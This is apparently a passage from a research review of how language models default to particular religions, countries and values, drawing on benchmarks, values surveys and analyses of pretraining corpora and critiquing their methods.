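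Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers from 0 (no religion) to 4 (mostly religious). The researchers then converted each score to 0 or 1, with 1 for any mention of a religious idea, practice or leader. The average was 0.084, so about one answer in twelve mentioned religion.

That number does not estimate how often chatbots leave religion out of ordinary advice, because the researchers selected questions where religion was relevant and models did poorly. They began with 837,989 real ChatGPT conversations and used two models to find questions for which an answer would probably be incomplete without religion or spirituality. After a manual review, 205 remained. They added 138 questions from religious and Jewish community sources, including 60 from Latter-day Saint materials. From these 343 they kept the 150 with the largest gap between what people expected and what models did, which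 made a low score likely.

The expectations came from a survey of 1,125 Americans, who each rated ten questions from 1 ("Definitely not") to 5 ("Definitely yes"). The average rating was about 3 ("Maybe"). Across the 343 questions, people's ratings and the models' scores were only weakly correlated (r = 0.257), so models did not reliably mention religion where people most expected it.

The survey asked whether people would *expect* a reference to religion in a conversation "between two ordinary people", not whether they would want one from a chatbot. "How old is the universe?" scored 0.65 on a yes-or-no version of the human scale, and it's hard to believe that most Americans want a religious reference in the answer. Many respondents may have been predicting that somebody would bring up religion.

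The judge also seems to have missed a religious reference in a GPT-5.4 answer that the paper prints as an example of no religious content. The answer suggests talking to "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". A spiritual advisor sounds like a religious leader, and the rubric is supposed to credit any mention of one. If the judge often overlooked such phrases, the true share is somewhat higher than one in twelve.

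The paper is inconsistent about which topics lead models to mention religion least. According to its abstract and discussion, models mention religion more for abstract questions about death or meaning than for practical ones about grief or marriage, but its results section reports higher scores for grief and lower ones for meaning and purpose. The low overall score is therefore much better supported than any claim about which topics get the most secular answers. Grok 4.20 mentioned religion more than the other models.

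Wingate and colleagues also read the documents in which OpenAI and Anthropic describe how their models should behave, and found almost no mentions of religion. They infer that nobody planned for the models to leave religion out, and that the omission emerged from more general incentives. This is plausible, but a document can affect how a model treats religion without mentioning it. A general rule against pushing personal beliefs on users could easily make a model avoid suggesting prayer.

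### Should a chatbot bring up religion?

The main argument for a secular answer is that the model has no information about the user's faith. A suggestion to pray may comfort one grieving person and offend another, and a user who wants religious advice can easily ask for it. Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably worry about seeming to proselytize. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users has more reason to worry about this than a friend advising someone they know.

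Models might also bring up religion unevenly. *When Personalization Becomes Bias* (2026), a study of religious framing in financial advice, treats such advice as something that should stay neutral. It cites Kucuk and Kocyigit (2023), who found that models drew disproportionately on Abrahamic traditions when answering moral dilemmas, and Demidova and colleagues (2024), who had models simulate debates between a Christian, a Hindu, a Muslim and a Jew. The Christian won disproportionately often in Arabic, English and Russian. A model that brought up religion unprompted in its advice might therefore mostly bring up Christianity.

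Leaving religion out of an answer is also a choice. Wingate and colleagues noticed in early tests that models often suggested a friend, teacher or coach but rarely a pastor, priest or imam, and that they suggested meditation but not prayer. A priest or imam may be the most accessible source of help for a believer whose marriage is failing, but someone in distress may not think to ask the chatbot about one. About three quarters of the world's people identify with a religion, and even the survey's non-religious respondents thought religion moderately relevant to the questions.

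The two sides conflict less than they seem to, since a model can mention religion without assuming that the user has one. For example, "If you belong to a religious community, someone there may be able to help" names no faith. That sentence fits an answer about grief or addiction better than one about the age of the universe. The benchmark gives credit for every mention of religion, even an unwanted one, so a model that recommended a Bible verse to everyone would get a perfect score.

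### Prompts that suggest no topic

The advice questions and the profile prompts give the model a task. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, removed the task as far as they could. They gave 16 open models one of 36 openings, such as "Actually,", "Let's break this down." or a punctuation mark, and had each model continue the text at temperature 1. They also left out the chat template, the hidden formatting that marks text as a conversation. With the template, the output was often just a question about what the user wanted to discuss.

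A labelling model sorted the 256,000 outputs by subject. The paper's abstract says that DeepSeek "often generates religious content", which refers to 4.6% of its outputs, compared with 2.6% for Qwen, 1.9% for Llama and less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open models. One DeepSeek output explains how to live by the Bible and cites Matthew, John and Hebrews.

The DeepSeek figure is based on two models, V3 and V3.1, which resembled each other less than models in the other families did, so it could come mainly from one of them. The labels are approximate, since three labelling models agreed on the subject for only 63% of a sample. But the gap between DeepSeek and GPT-OSS is about a hundredfold, too large for labelling errors to explain easily.

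These percentages measure how often religion is the main subject of a text, not which religion a model assumes. A sermon counts as religion, but a love story that ends with a church wedding would probably count as literature. A model could therefore score low and still make nearly all its characters Christian. The figures also don't predict how a chatbot will behave, because chatbots always use a template. Kwon and Zou found that the subjects a model wrote about most were a poor guide to the tasks it did well.

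### Whose judgments a model resembles

A model that never mentions religion or nationality could still judge things the way one group of people does. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues tested this in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2025). They used texts that people from different groups had already rated for offensiveness and politeness on a five-point scale. They had GPT-4o and a Claude model rate the same texts without giving the models an identity, then calculated how far each model's ratings were from each group's.

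Both models' ratings were closer to those of white raters than to those of Black raters, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. For offensiveness, the distance grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age, or roughly 0.4 points between a 25-year-old and a 65-year-old. For politeness, both models' ratings were further from those of people who had not finished high school than from those of people with more education. Neither model's ratings were significantly closer to those of men or women.

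In a second test for a default identity, the researchers told the models to answer as a person with a particular age, race, gender, job and education, and checked which descriptions changed the ratings least. If a model had a default identity, describing it should barely change the ratings. The results didn't point to a default. GPT-4o's offensiveness ratings moved more for a non-binary person (0.29 points) than for a man (0.18) or a woman (0.20), but its politeness ratings didn't show this pattern, and neither did Claude's.

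Irrelevant details such as a house number or a star sign also changed the ratings, sometimes by more than the demographic ones did. Schäfer and colleagues conclude that neither model has a clear default persona. Their data didn't include the raters' religion and used American racial categories, so the study is useful here mainly as a caution that a model can be measurably closer to one group's judgments without behaving consistently like a member of that group. Counts of characters can't measure either tendency.

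### Christian characters and secular advice

It may seem odd that models could treat Christianity as the usual religion in a profile and then ignore religion when someone asks about forgiveness. The two results are compatible because they measure different parts of the same product:

$$P(\text{Christianity}) = P(\text{any religion}) \times P(\text{Christianity} \mid \text{any religion})$$

How often a model mentions Christianity is the product of two factors, how often it mentions any religion and how often that religion is Christianity. The omission benchmark measures only the first, since its judge doesn't record which religion an answer mentions. A prompt that requires a religion and offers no secular option would make the first factor 1 and measure only the second. The profile study comes close, but its menu includes "unaffiliated". The Indian prompts are about rituals, which also pushes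 the first factor close to 1, but their second factor concerns Hinduism instead of Christianity.

Suppose a model mentions religion in 8% of its advice, and three quarters of those mentions are Christian. Christianity then appears in 6% of its advice. If the same model must give every character in its stories a religion, and chooses Christianity three quarters of the time, its stories would look strongly Christian and its advice almost entirely secular, even though Christianity's share of the religions mentioned is the same in both.

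The second factor may vary between tasks. GPT-4o's agnostic characters show how much the surrounding details can matter, and a model might default to Christianity in a grandmother's profile but to Buddhism in advice on stress. None of the models in the profile study appears in the omission benchmark, so the two sets of figures can't be multiplied. A researcher could measure both factors in a single current model fairly easily by asking it for stories, profiles and advice without giving it a list of religions, then recording whether each answer mentions religion and, if so, which one.

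Even that would miss religion that is implied but not named. Advice to wait until "after the holidays" to discuss a divorce, meaning Christmas, relies on a Christian calendar without mentioning a religion. A judge that looks for prayers and pastors would score it as secular. The readers in the India study could pick up such clues from food, names and ceremonies.

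## Comparisons of model answers with national surveys

A chatbot's answers to questions about abortion, trust or national pride may match those of Swedes much better than those of Jordanians, even if it never mentions Sweden. Researchers look for such resemblances by giving a model the questions from an international survey, without naming a country, and finding the country whose respondents' answers are closest to the model's.

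### Matching a model to a country

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, did this for one Anthropic model. They used 2,556 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center's international surveys and the World Values Survey, which has run in waves since the 1980s. For each question, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the options with the shares of a country's respondents who chose them. The model's similarity to that country is the average, over all questions, of

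$$1-\mathrm{JSD}(P_{\text{model}},\,P_{\text{country}})$$

where JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance. It is 0 when the two sets of shares are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all.

One survey question is whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. If all other respondents chose democracy, the model's similarity is about 0.55 to the United States and 0.22 to Russia. The model's answers are therefore rated closer to Americans' than to Russians', although they are far more one-sided than Americans' answers.

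Across all questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish didn't make the answers most similar to those of speakers of those languages. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a newer study of political answers in 16 languages, also found little sign that answers in a language reflect its speakers' culture. Groups of languages with similar answers matched the political scientist Samuel Huntington's "civilizations" barely better than chance (the median agreement was 0.03, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match).

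### The map of values

Many later studies replace the long list of questions with ten from the World Values Survey. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used these ten to place countries on a map with two axes.

| Axis | Low end | High end | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | Survival: security comes first and trust is low | Self-expression: tolerance, participation and quality of life | Happiness, trust in people, signing petitions, homosexuality, choice of national goals |
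| Vertical | Traditional: religion, obedience and national pride | Secular-rational: less weight on religion and authority | Importance of God, abortion, national pride, respect for authority, qualities children should learn |

Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, placed five OpenAI models on this map. (The final version, from 2024, goes up to GPT-4o.) They took each answer, subtracted the human average and divided by the standard deviation, which gives a standardized answer z for each question q. The position is then

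$$x = 1.81\sum_q a_q z_q + 0.38, \qquad y = 1.61\sum_q b_q z_q - 0.01$$

The weights a and b come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums that best summarize how people's answers vary. A country's position is the average of its respondents' positions, and the model's position is calculated in the same way as a single respondent's. The two axes capture only 39% of the variation in human answers, so two respondents at the same point can answer many questions differently.

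The prompt described each model as "an average human being" responding to a survey. GPT-4o's answers were 0.20 units from Finland's and 0.21 from Andorra's, GPT-4 Turbo's were 0.21 from the Netherlands', and GPT-3.5 Turbo's were 0.24 from Sweden's. All three models were farthest from Jordan, at distances of 4.10 to 5.14. Since the prompt didn't name a country, these answers are defaults of a sort, but they are odd ones for an average human being because these four European countries have only a small share of the world's population.

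All five models leaned towards self-expression but differed on the vertical axis. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the test with twelve models and found the same pattern. The ten that answered every question all landed in the self-expression half, including four from Chinese developers. On the vertical axis, the ten ranged from −1.72 for GPT-4o mini to 3.96 for Qwen2.5 3B, a wider gap than the one between GPT-4o and Jordan. The developer's country may matter more for other questions. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) found that Western models ranked autonomy highly and Chinese models ranked harmony highly.

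The most recent models in these comparisons are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked these models what share of a population would choose each answer to a question, and compared the results with surveys from 40 countries. Their version of the map has a smaller scale, on which the average country is 0.40 units from the centre. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's true position. Always answering with the centre of the map would have been more accurate, so these defaults are not a neutral world average. Daryani and colleagues don't report which countries the defaults resemble most.

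### Eight models and six countries

In December 2025, Luther and Brown used a different questionnaire in *The American Ghost in the Machine*. Its 24 questions, mostly about work and private life, produce scores on six dimensions defined by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. Each model took the survey 50 times at the highest temperature, answering as "an average person" with no country specified. Luther and Brown then added up the differences between the model's six scores and those of each of six countries (China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States). They repeated the survey with each country named in the system prompt.

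The last column of the table, calculated from the published totals, shows how much closer the answers came to the right countries than the default answers did.

| Model | Nearest country by default | Distance to it | Distance to the US | Change in total distance when the prompt names the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | United States | 52 | 52 | −24% |
| GPT-5 | United States | 87 | 87 | −14% |
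| DeepSeek V3 | United States | 98 | 98 | −14% |
| GPT-4.1 | United States | 108 | 108 | −4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | United States | 114 | 114 | −11% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Iran | 68 | 181 | +38% |
| GPT-4 | Iran | 89 | 195 | −6% |
| Mistral Large | Japan | 179 | 192 | −25% |

Five of the eight models were nearest to the United States, and the model nearest to it came from a Chinese company. But Llama 3.1 and GPT-4 were farther from the United States than from any of the other five countries. Iran's scores are within about 10 points of 50 on five of the six dimensions, so a model that gives middling answers will be close to Iran. This probably explains most of these two models' closeness to it.

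The distances also depend on how Luther and Brown fitted the answers to Hofstede's scale. They shifted each dimension so that the midpoint between its highest and lowest scores, over all models and prompts, was 50, so a single extreme result can shift every model's scores. Llama 3.1, answering as a French person, scored 113 for indulgence, and the next highest score was 93. Without that result, every other indulgence score would rise by about 10 points. The five American results would still hold, but Llama 3.1 would be about as close to France as to Iran.

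The comparison included only six countries, and France was the only Western one besides the United States, which also weakens the finding that the United States was nearest. Tao and colleagues compared the models they tested with 107 countries, and the nearest were mostly in northern Europe.

### Naming a country in the prompt

If a model can answer like people in another country when asked to, its default answers can't simply be due to ignorance of that country. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argin et al., 2025) reports that models often have local knowledge but don't use it until the prompt makes the cultural context explicit.

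Naming the country in the prompt helps on average, but it can make a good match worse. When Tao and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was born and living in a given country, the average distance between its answers and the country's true position fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36, but for Finland, where the default answers were already very close, it rose from 0.20 to 2.43. Similarly, in Luther and Brown's test, naming the United States moved DeepSeek V3.1's answers from 52 to 98 points away from the country's position. One possible reason is that naming a country leads the model to give an exaggerated version of its people's views.

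The models Luther and Brown tested did worst on France. Naming France in the prompt increased the combined distance between the models' answers and French survey answers by 14%. When answering as French people, all eight models gave answers closer to those of Americans than to those of the French.

*Prompt and Prejudice*, a 2026 Princeton senior thesis, compared eight models with eight countries on the values map. The models' default positions covered a much narrower area than the countries did. Naming a country often moved a model closer to it, but unevenly and not always in the right direction. For example, a model that starts three units east of a country and ends up one unit east and two units north is closer than before, though it should have moved straight west. People's names also changed the answers, but less reliably than naming the country.

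Naming the country improves newer models' answers more. In the study by Daryani and colleagues, it cut the models' average distance from the survey results by 61% to 71%, to between 0.15 and 0.24 units. In Tao and colleagues' test, it cut GPT-4o's average distance by only 35%. The form of the question may explain part of the difference, since Daryani and colleagues asked about a whole population and Tao and colleagues asked the model to play one person. The newer models' average error still ranged from 0.09 for Iran to 0.40 for Thailand, and four of the five countries or territories they placed least accurately were in East and Southeast Asia.

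### Questions about religion

The values map reflects religion through respondents' answers about the importance of God and whether they choose religious faith as a quality for children to learn. Both belong to the vertical axis, on which models disagree the most. The map therefore does not support the idea that models in general have a religious or a secular default.

A model's position on this axis might be related to the religion of the characters it invents. GPT-4o mini, which made most of its characters Christian in the profile study, is on the traditional side of Nguyen and Ahmad's map. GPT-4o, which made 85% of its characters agnostic when given a personality test, is close to the middle. But these are only two models, and they invented their characters in response to very different prompts.

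Naming a country in a prompt can shift a model's answers from leaving out religious views to stereotyping them. Durmus and colleagues' model gave a probability of 0.8% to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable, a view held by about 31% of both Americans and Russians. When asked how someone from Russia would respond, the model cited Orthodox Christian morality and raised the probability to 73.9%, more than twice the share of Russians who held that view.

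In *Mind the Gap*, Shankar, Vedanta and colleagues (2026) focused on religion in 12 Asian countries and territories, comparing models' answer probabilities with Pew's surveys of religion in the region. Their two main measures score how far the probabilities diverge from the survey results. A supporting score, called representativeness, is 100% when the two match exactly and falls the further the probabilities would have to move along the answer scale to match. They conclude that models represent opinion well on general social issues but consistently fail on religion, although their own breakdown of the representativeness scores shows more mixed results.

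| Subject of the question | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Government and politics | 95.2% | 94.6% |
| Religion | 90.2% | 89.9% |
| Age, education, region and other demographics | 88.8% | 90.8% |
| Everything else | 92.8% | 89.5% |

Both models score lower on religion than on politics, but religion is not the lowest-scoring category for either. On both main measures, Gemini's answers about religion were slightly closer to public opinion than its other answers. These figures are stronger evidence that the models do well on politics than that they have a special problem with religion.

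Prompts in local languages gave mixed results too. Asking Gemma 3 12B questions in Sinhala instead of English reduced the divergence between its answers and Sri Lankan opinion on religion from 0.47 to 0.32, on a scale from 0 to 1, but reduced a second measure of the gap only from 0.49 to 0.47. Llama 3.2 1B's answers were far from opinion in Taiwan in both English (0.88) and Chinese (0.81). The study compares the models with Asian populations but not Western ones, so it can't show whose religious views the models express instead.

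### Unstable answers

All these comparisons assume that a model has a fairly stable answer to each question. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, tested this with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements that respondents must agree or disagree with. The quiz places them on a left–right axis and a libertarian–authoritarian axis.

Most models wouldn't choose an option unless the prompt forced them to. Without such an instruction, four of the ten models gave no usable answers, and even the model that answered most often gave none for about a quarter of the statements. Models usually responded that an AI has no personal opinions. Röttger and colleagues argue that we can learn little about a model from a side it takes only when forced.

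Small changes in wording also changed the answers. GPT-3.5 went from agreeing that sex outside marriage is usually immoral to disagreeing when the prompt asked for its "view" instead of its "thoughts". Across ten paraphrases of the question, its answers to 23 of the 62 statements were contradictory. Its overall position moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same chart. But both GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the other model tested, stayed in the left-libertarian quarter in all ten versions.

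Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of question format on models' answers with the differences between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from Durmus and colleagues' collection. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's full text instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. They also found that a model's resemblance to a culture on some questions poorly predicted its resemblance on others.

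Khan and colleagues also found problems with forced choice. An earlier paper made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and drew conclusions about how models value people of different countries. Its main findings did not hold up when Khan and colleagues gave a model the option of indifference.

Nguyen and Ahmad measured the noise on the values map itself. For each model and question, they calculated

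$$\mathrm{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{models}}}$$

The ratio is the spread of the answers over repeated runs plus their spread over 30 wordings, divided by the spread between models. It was above 1 for 49 of 117 combinations (42%). Changing the prompt's tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 map units. For the question about God, the median ratio was 1.45 with the phrase "the role of God" and 0.95 with the survey's own wording, which asks how important God is.

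Llama 3.1 8B and AceGPT, a model trained for Arabic, could not be placed on the map because they refused some of the questions. Llama never answered those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT never answered the one on national pride. The map therefore leaves out models that avoid the subjects on which countries differ most.

### What averaging can fix

Researchers usually address the effects of prompt wording by averaging over many wordings. Tao and colleagues used ten and found no systematic effect of any one of them. But their versions differ only in phrases such as "average human being" and "typical person", and all use the same option order and the same instruction to give a number without reasons. Averaging removes random variation, but not an error that every version shares. Tone can cause such an error, since both the friendly and the combative prompts tended to push Nguyen and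 Ahmad's models towards self-expression and secular values.

Daryani and colleagues avoid some of the difficulty by asking the model for a percentage for each option. The model then doesn't have to take a side, and researchers don't have to treat variation between its answers as variation between people. They cite Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), who changed the prompts in a similar test and still got nearly the same percentages, with correlations above 0.96.

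Nguyen and Ahmad's ratio divides the noise by the differences between models. If every model gave the same strongly Western answer, the denominator would be close to zero and the ratio would be huge, even though the Western tilt would be clear. A high ratio is therefore a reason not to rank models against each other, but it isn't evidence against a tilt they share.

Most of the models tested therefore still lean towards self-expression when asked in English and given no country, and they answer more like people in rich Western countries than like people in Jordan or Libya. The largest shift from a change of tone was 2.4 units, which is less than the 4.1 units between GPT-4o and Jordan. A shift of that size could easily move the model past Finland and a dozen other countries, so which country comes out nearest means little. The position on the traditional–secular axis is too unstable to support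 any general claim about religion.

### Shared values and assumed institutions

A model's survey answers can reflect a country's values without the model defaulting to that country's institutions. GPT-4o's answers are close to Finland's, but that gives no reason to expect it to explain the Finnish system when someone asks about pensions. Similarly, a Canadian may agree with Swedes about most things and still explain Canadian tax law when asked about taxes.

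An audit of institutions counts how often a model picks each country, and a model can pick none. A values survey, by contrast, always produces a nearest country, even when no country is close, as with Mistral Large and Japan. A model's answers could also resemble a country's because they blend the views of several others, without the model having learned much about that country.

None of these studies measured both institutional defaults and values in the same model. The closest overlap is Llama 3.1 8B. In Wang and Suresh's audit of public rules, the model applied American rules more often to English prompts than to Chinese ones. Nguyen and Ahmad also tested it, but could not place it on the map because of its refusals. The much larger Llama 3.1 405B was farther from the United States than from any other country in Luther and Brown's survey. This suggests that a model that defaults to American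 institutions may not also express American values, but models of such different sizes can behave differently.

Tao and colleagues warn that a model's survey answers may not predict its behaviour in ordinary conversations. A direct and inexpensive test, which is still missing, would be to give 20 or 30 current models both the 60 questions about public rules and a values survey, without naming a country in either. This would show whether the models that assume American rules most often also give survey answers closest to those of Americans.

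## Tracing cultural defaults to pretraining text

The obvious explanation for an American or Christian default is that the model learned from mostly American or mostly Christian text. Checking this requires the training text, which the companies behind the best-known chatbots don't publish, so researchers study open corpora and the models trained on them.

### What the corpora contain

Most pretraining text now comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2025) found that about 40% of Common Crawl's documents are in English. The English share of training corpora is often much larger. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) gives figures of about 93% of the text for GPT-3 and 90% for Llama 2, both now historical models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report for a more recent family of open models, reports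 that the developers kept only English web pages.

Other countries are still well represented. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents 118 million state media articles in 114 languages, extracted from two open web corpora. Such corpora contain a good deal of text about foreign institutions, which fits the finding that models trained on them almost always give answers that suit the user's country when the prompt names it.

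The main corpus for Olmo 3 contains 5.93 trillion tokens. Web pages make up 76.1% and academic PDFs 13.6%, and most of the rest is code and mathematics. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up only 0.04%. Older corpora such as The Pile, which was used to train GPT-J and Pythia, contained a larger share of text from hand-picked sources.

The 0.04% understates the amount of reference writing, because ordinary web pages include a lot of similar text. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text by topic and format, and measured how two common quality filters change the mixture. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that a model rates as educational, and DCLM-fasttext keeps pages that resemble a reference set of mostly GPT-4 conversations.

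| Share of the text | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages about religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% |

A developer who wants more educational text can therefore raise the share of religious text by about 70% without ever thinking about religion.

These figures don't show how much of the text is Christian, because the religion category covers every faith. They also don't show whether dictionary glosses were common enough to explain the clergy definitions, because dictionaries share a category with tables and datasheets.

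Religious text is far more prominent in the pretraining data for smaller languages. FineWeb2 covers 1,868 language-script combinations, and 1,320 of them get more than half their documents from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model's defaults in those languages might draw much more on the Bible than its defaults in English do, but the counts of invented characters' religions come mostly from English prompts.

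### American English as a clue to origin

Many web pages don't state which country they come from, and there appears to be no recent breakdown of an open corpus by country. Spelling and vocabulary are a rough guide to where text comes from. Nayeem and Rafiei took 1,813 pairs of American and British forms and calculated how often the American form appeared in each corpus, as a percentage of all uses of the pair. If a corpus contained "color" 80 times and "colour" 20 times, that pair would score 80%. The table gives the averages.

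| Corpus | American share, spelling | American share, vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| BookCorpus (2015) | 87% | 75% |
| C4, web pages (2020) | 75% | 67% |
| RefinedWeb, web pages (2023) | 77% | 68% |
| Wikipedia (2024) | 73% | 61% |
| RedPajama, mixed sources (2024, sample) | 76% | 66% |
| Dolma, mixed sources (2024, sample) | 77% | 68% |

People outside the United States also use American spelling, so these figures don't show that three quarters of the text comes from there. But British forms are standard in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand as well as Britain, so the remaining quarter is divided among many countries with different institutions. American text can produce an American default without being a majority, as long as it outweighs the text from any other single country.

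The models' output shows the same lean. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked ten models encyclopedic questions in ordinary English, between 69% and 79% of each model's answers were closer to American than to British usage. The developer's country made little difference, with 74% for StableLM 2, from a British company, and 75% for China's DeepSeek-V3. In a separate test of ten models, five of them base models, every model gave the British version of a sentence a lower probability than the American one, even when both had the same number of tokens.

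The corpus, the probabilities and the output all favor American spelling, which is good evidence that this default comes at least partly from the training text. It's weaker evidence about institutions, because a model can write "color" and still explain British tax law. The corpus shares are close to the 74.5% of English answers that applied American rules in the audit of public rules, but the match means little because the audit required models to give a single answer.

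The language of the text also affects which countries appear in it. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) compared English text from a collection of captioned images with a balanced sample in French, German, Spanish and Japanese. The mix of countries differed considerably between the two, although rich countries were prominent in both. A similar difference between Chinese and English web text could explain why chatbots apply Chinese rules to questions asked in Chinese.

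### Tracing foods and clothes to documents

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) developed MEMOed, a method for finding where a particular answer came from, which corpus averages can't show. They applied it to OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, because its corpus, Dolma, is open and searchable.

They gave the model unfinished texts about people from 110 cultures, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". For each culture, the model completed one text about food and one about clothing, 300 times each at temperature 1. A second model then listed the foods and garments in the completions.

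For each item, the researchers first looked for documents that could have taught the model to link it to a culture. They scored how strongly a document focuses on that culture with a signal-to-noise ratio:

$$d_{\mathrm{SNR}} = \log_2\left(\frac{\text{mentions of the culture}}{\text{mentions of all other cultures}+\epsilon}\right)$$

The term ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A score of 0 or more means the document mentions the culture at least as often as all others combined. Such a document counts as evidence if the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, which is the most text OLMo-7B could process at once. A document with a score between −1 and 0 counts only if the culture and the item appear within two sentences of each other.

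Take an invented travel article about kimonos that mentions Japan six times, South Korea four times and Vietnam once.

| Culture | Calculation | Score | Does the article link it to "kimono"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | log₂(6/5) | 0.26 | Yes, if the two words are within 2,048 tokens |
| South Korea | log₂(4/7) | −0.81 | Only if they are within two sentences |
| Vietnam | log₂(1/10) | −3.32 | No |

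The next step is to calculate the contribution score, which is the number of documents that count as evidence divided by the number that mention the item. If 1,000 documents mention kimonos and 400 of them link kimonos to Japan, Japan's score is 0.4.

Finally, the researchers compared the contribution scores of all the cultures for which the model had generated the item. They classified the item as memorized for a culture if that culture's score was at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average (a z-score of at least 2.6). When the model had generated an item for five or fewer cultures, they instead chose the culture with the highest score, provided that score was above 1/110.

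Among n cultures, the highest possible z-score is √(n−1), which occurs when one culture has all the evidence. For six or seven cultures that is at most 2.45, so under these rules an item generated for that many cultures can never count as memorized, however strong the evidence.

### Nearly half the foods, but few of the answers

The model produced 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments. The method classified 46% of the foods and 26% of the garments as memorized for at least one culture. Each item counts once in these percentages, however often the model generated it, and counting every answer instead gives very different results.

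| Kind of item | Share of different foods | Share of food answers | Share of different garments | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized for the culture in the prompt | 46% | 4% | 26% | 1% |
| Generated for at least half of all cultures, such as chicken or jeans | 4% | 79% | 11% | 91% |
| Memorized for a different culture | Included in the first row | 11% | Included in the first row | 4% |
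| Looser version of a memorized item, such as "robe" for "kimono" | 31% | 5% | 32% | 3% |

Most answers therefore named something generic, but the proportion varied widely between cultures. Memorized foods made up 42% of the answers about Mexicans and none of those about Trinidadians. Only 45 of the 110 cultures had any memorized garments.

Several of these patterns reflect patterns in the pretraining text. The next table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order is identical, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

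| What the researchers compared | Food | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that mention a culture, and items memorized for it | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| How much more frequent a generic item is than the memorized ones, and how many cultures the model gives it to | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Documents about a culture's food or clothing, and how often its items appear in answers about others | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Documents about a culture's food, and how often answers about that culture contain another's items | −0.52 | Not reported |

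Almost all the generic garments appeared in the corpus at least 1,000 times as often as the memorized ones. The correlations are fairly strong, but they leave a lot of variation unexplained. The number of looser items, such as "robe", barely correlated with the number of items the model had memorized for a culture (−0.03 for food and 0.17 for clothing).

An item assigned to another culture can still be a reasonable answer. The method assigned biryani to India and the hijab to Iran, so it treated biryani for a Pakistani and a hijab for a Saudi as borrowed, though both are ordinary answers. A method that looks for a single standout culture will work poorly for items that several countries share, and religions are an extreme example. The documents that mention hijabs, Iran and Saudi Arabia together are largely about politics and women's rights, so the link may partly reflect news coverage.

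Li and colleagues did not study religion or public institutions, and every prompt named a culture, so their results are closer to stereotypes than to defaults. Their percentages therefore can't be applied to the Church of England or American tax law. But they also found that very frequent items can crowd out more suitable ones, even when the prompt specifies the culture, and that general finding does apply here. Their approach applies too, since anyone can search an open corpus for a phrase such as "not a member of the clergy" and compare its frequency with that of similar phrases.

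### When more text doesn't help

Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, found that models do not always handle the most common names best in Arabic, so frequency is not the whole explanation. They gave models short texts in Arabic and in English translation, and asked them to pick out the place, dish or name in each. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B, now an old model.

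| Type of item | Arab, in Arabic | Western, in Arabic | Arab, in English | Western, in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 80.7% | 95.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| Women's names | 63.4% | 77.4% | 99.9% | 99.1% |
| Food | 84.1% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| Religious places | 82.5% | 83.0% | 98.5% | 97.7% |

The large gaps in Arabic for places and women's names almost disappear in English, so unfamiliarity with Arab culture alone doesn't explain them. Religious places show hardly any gap in either language.

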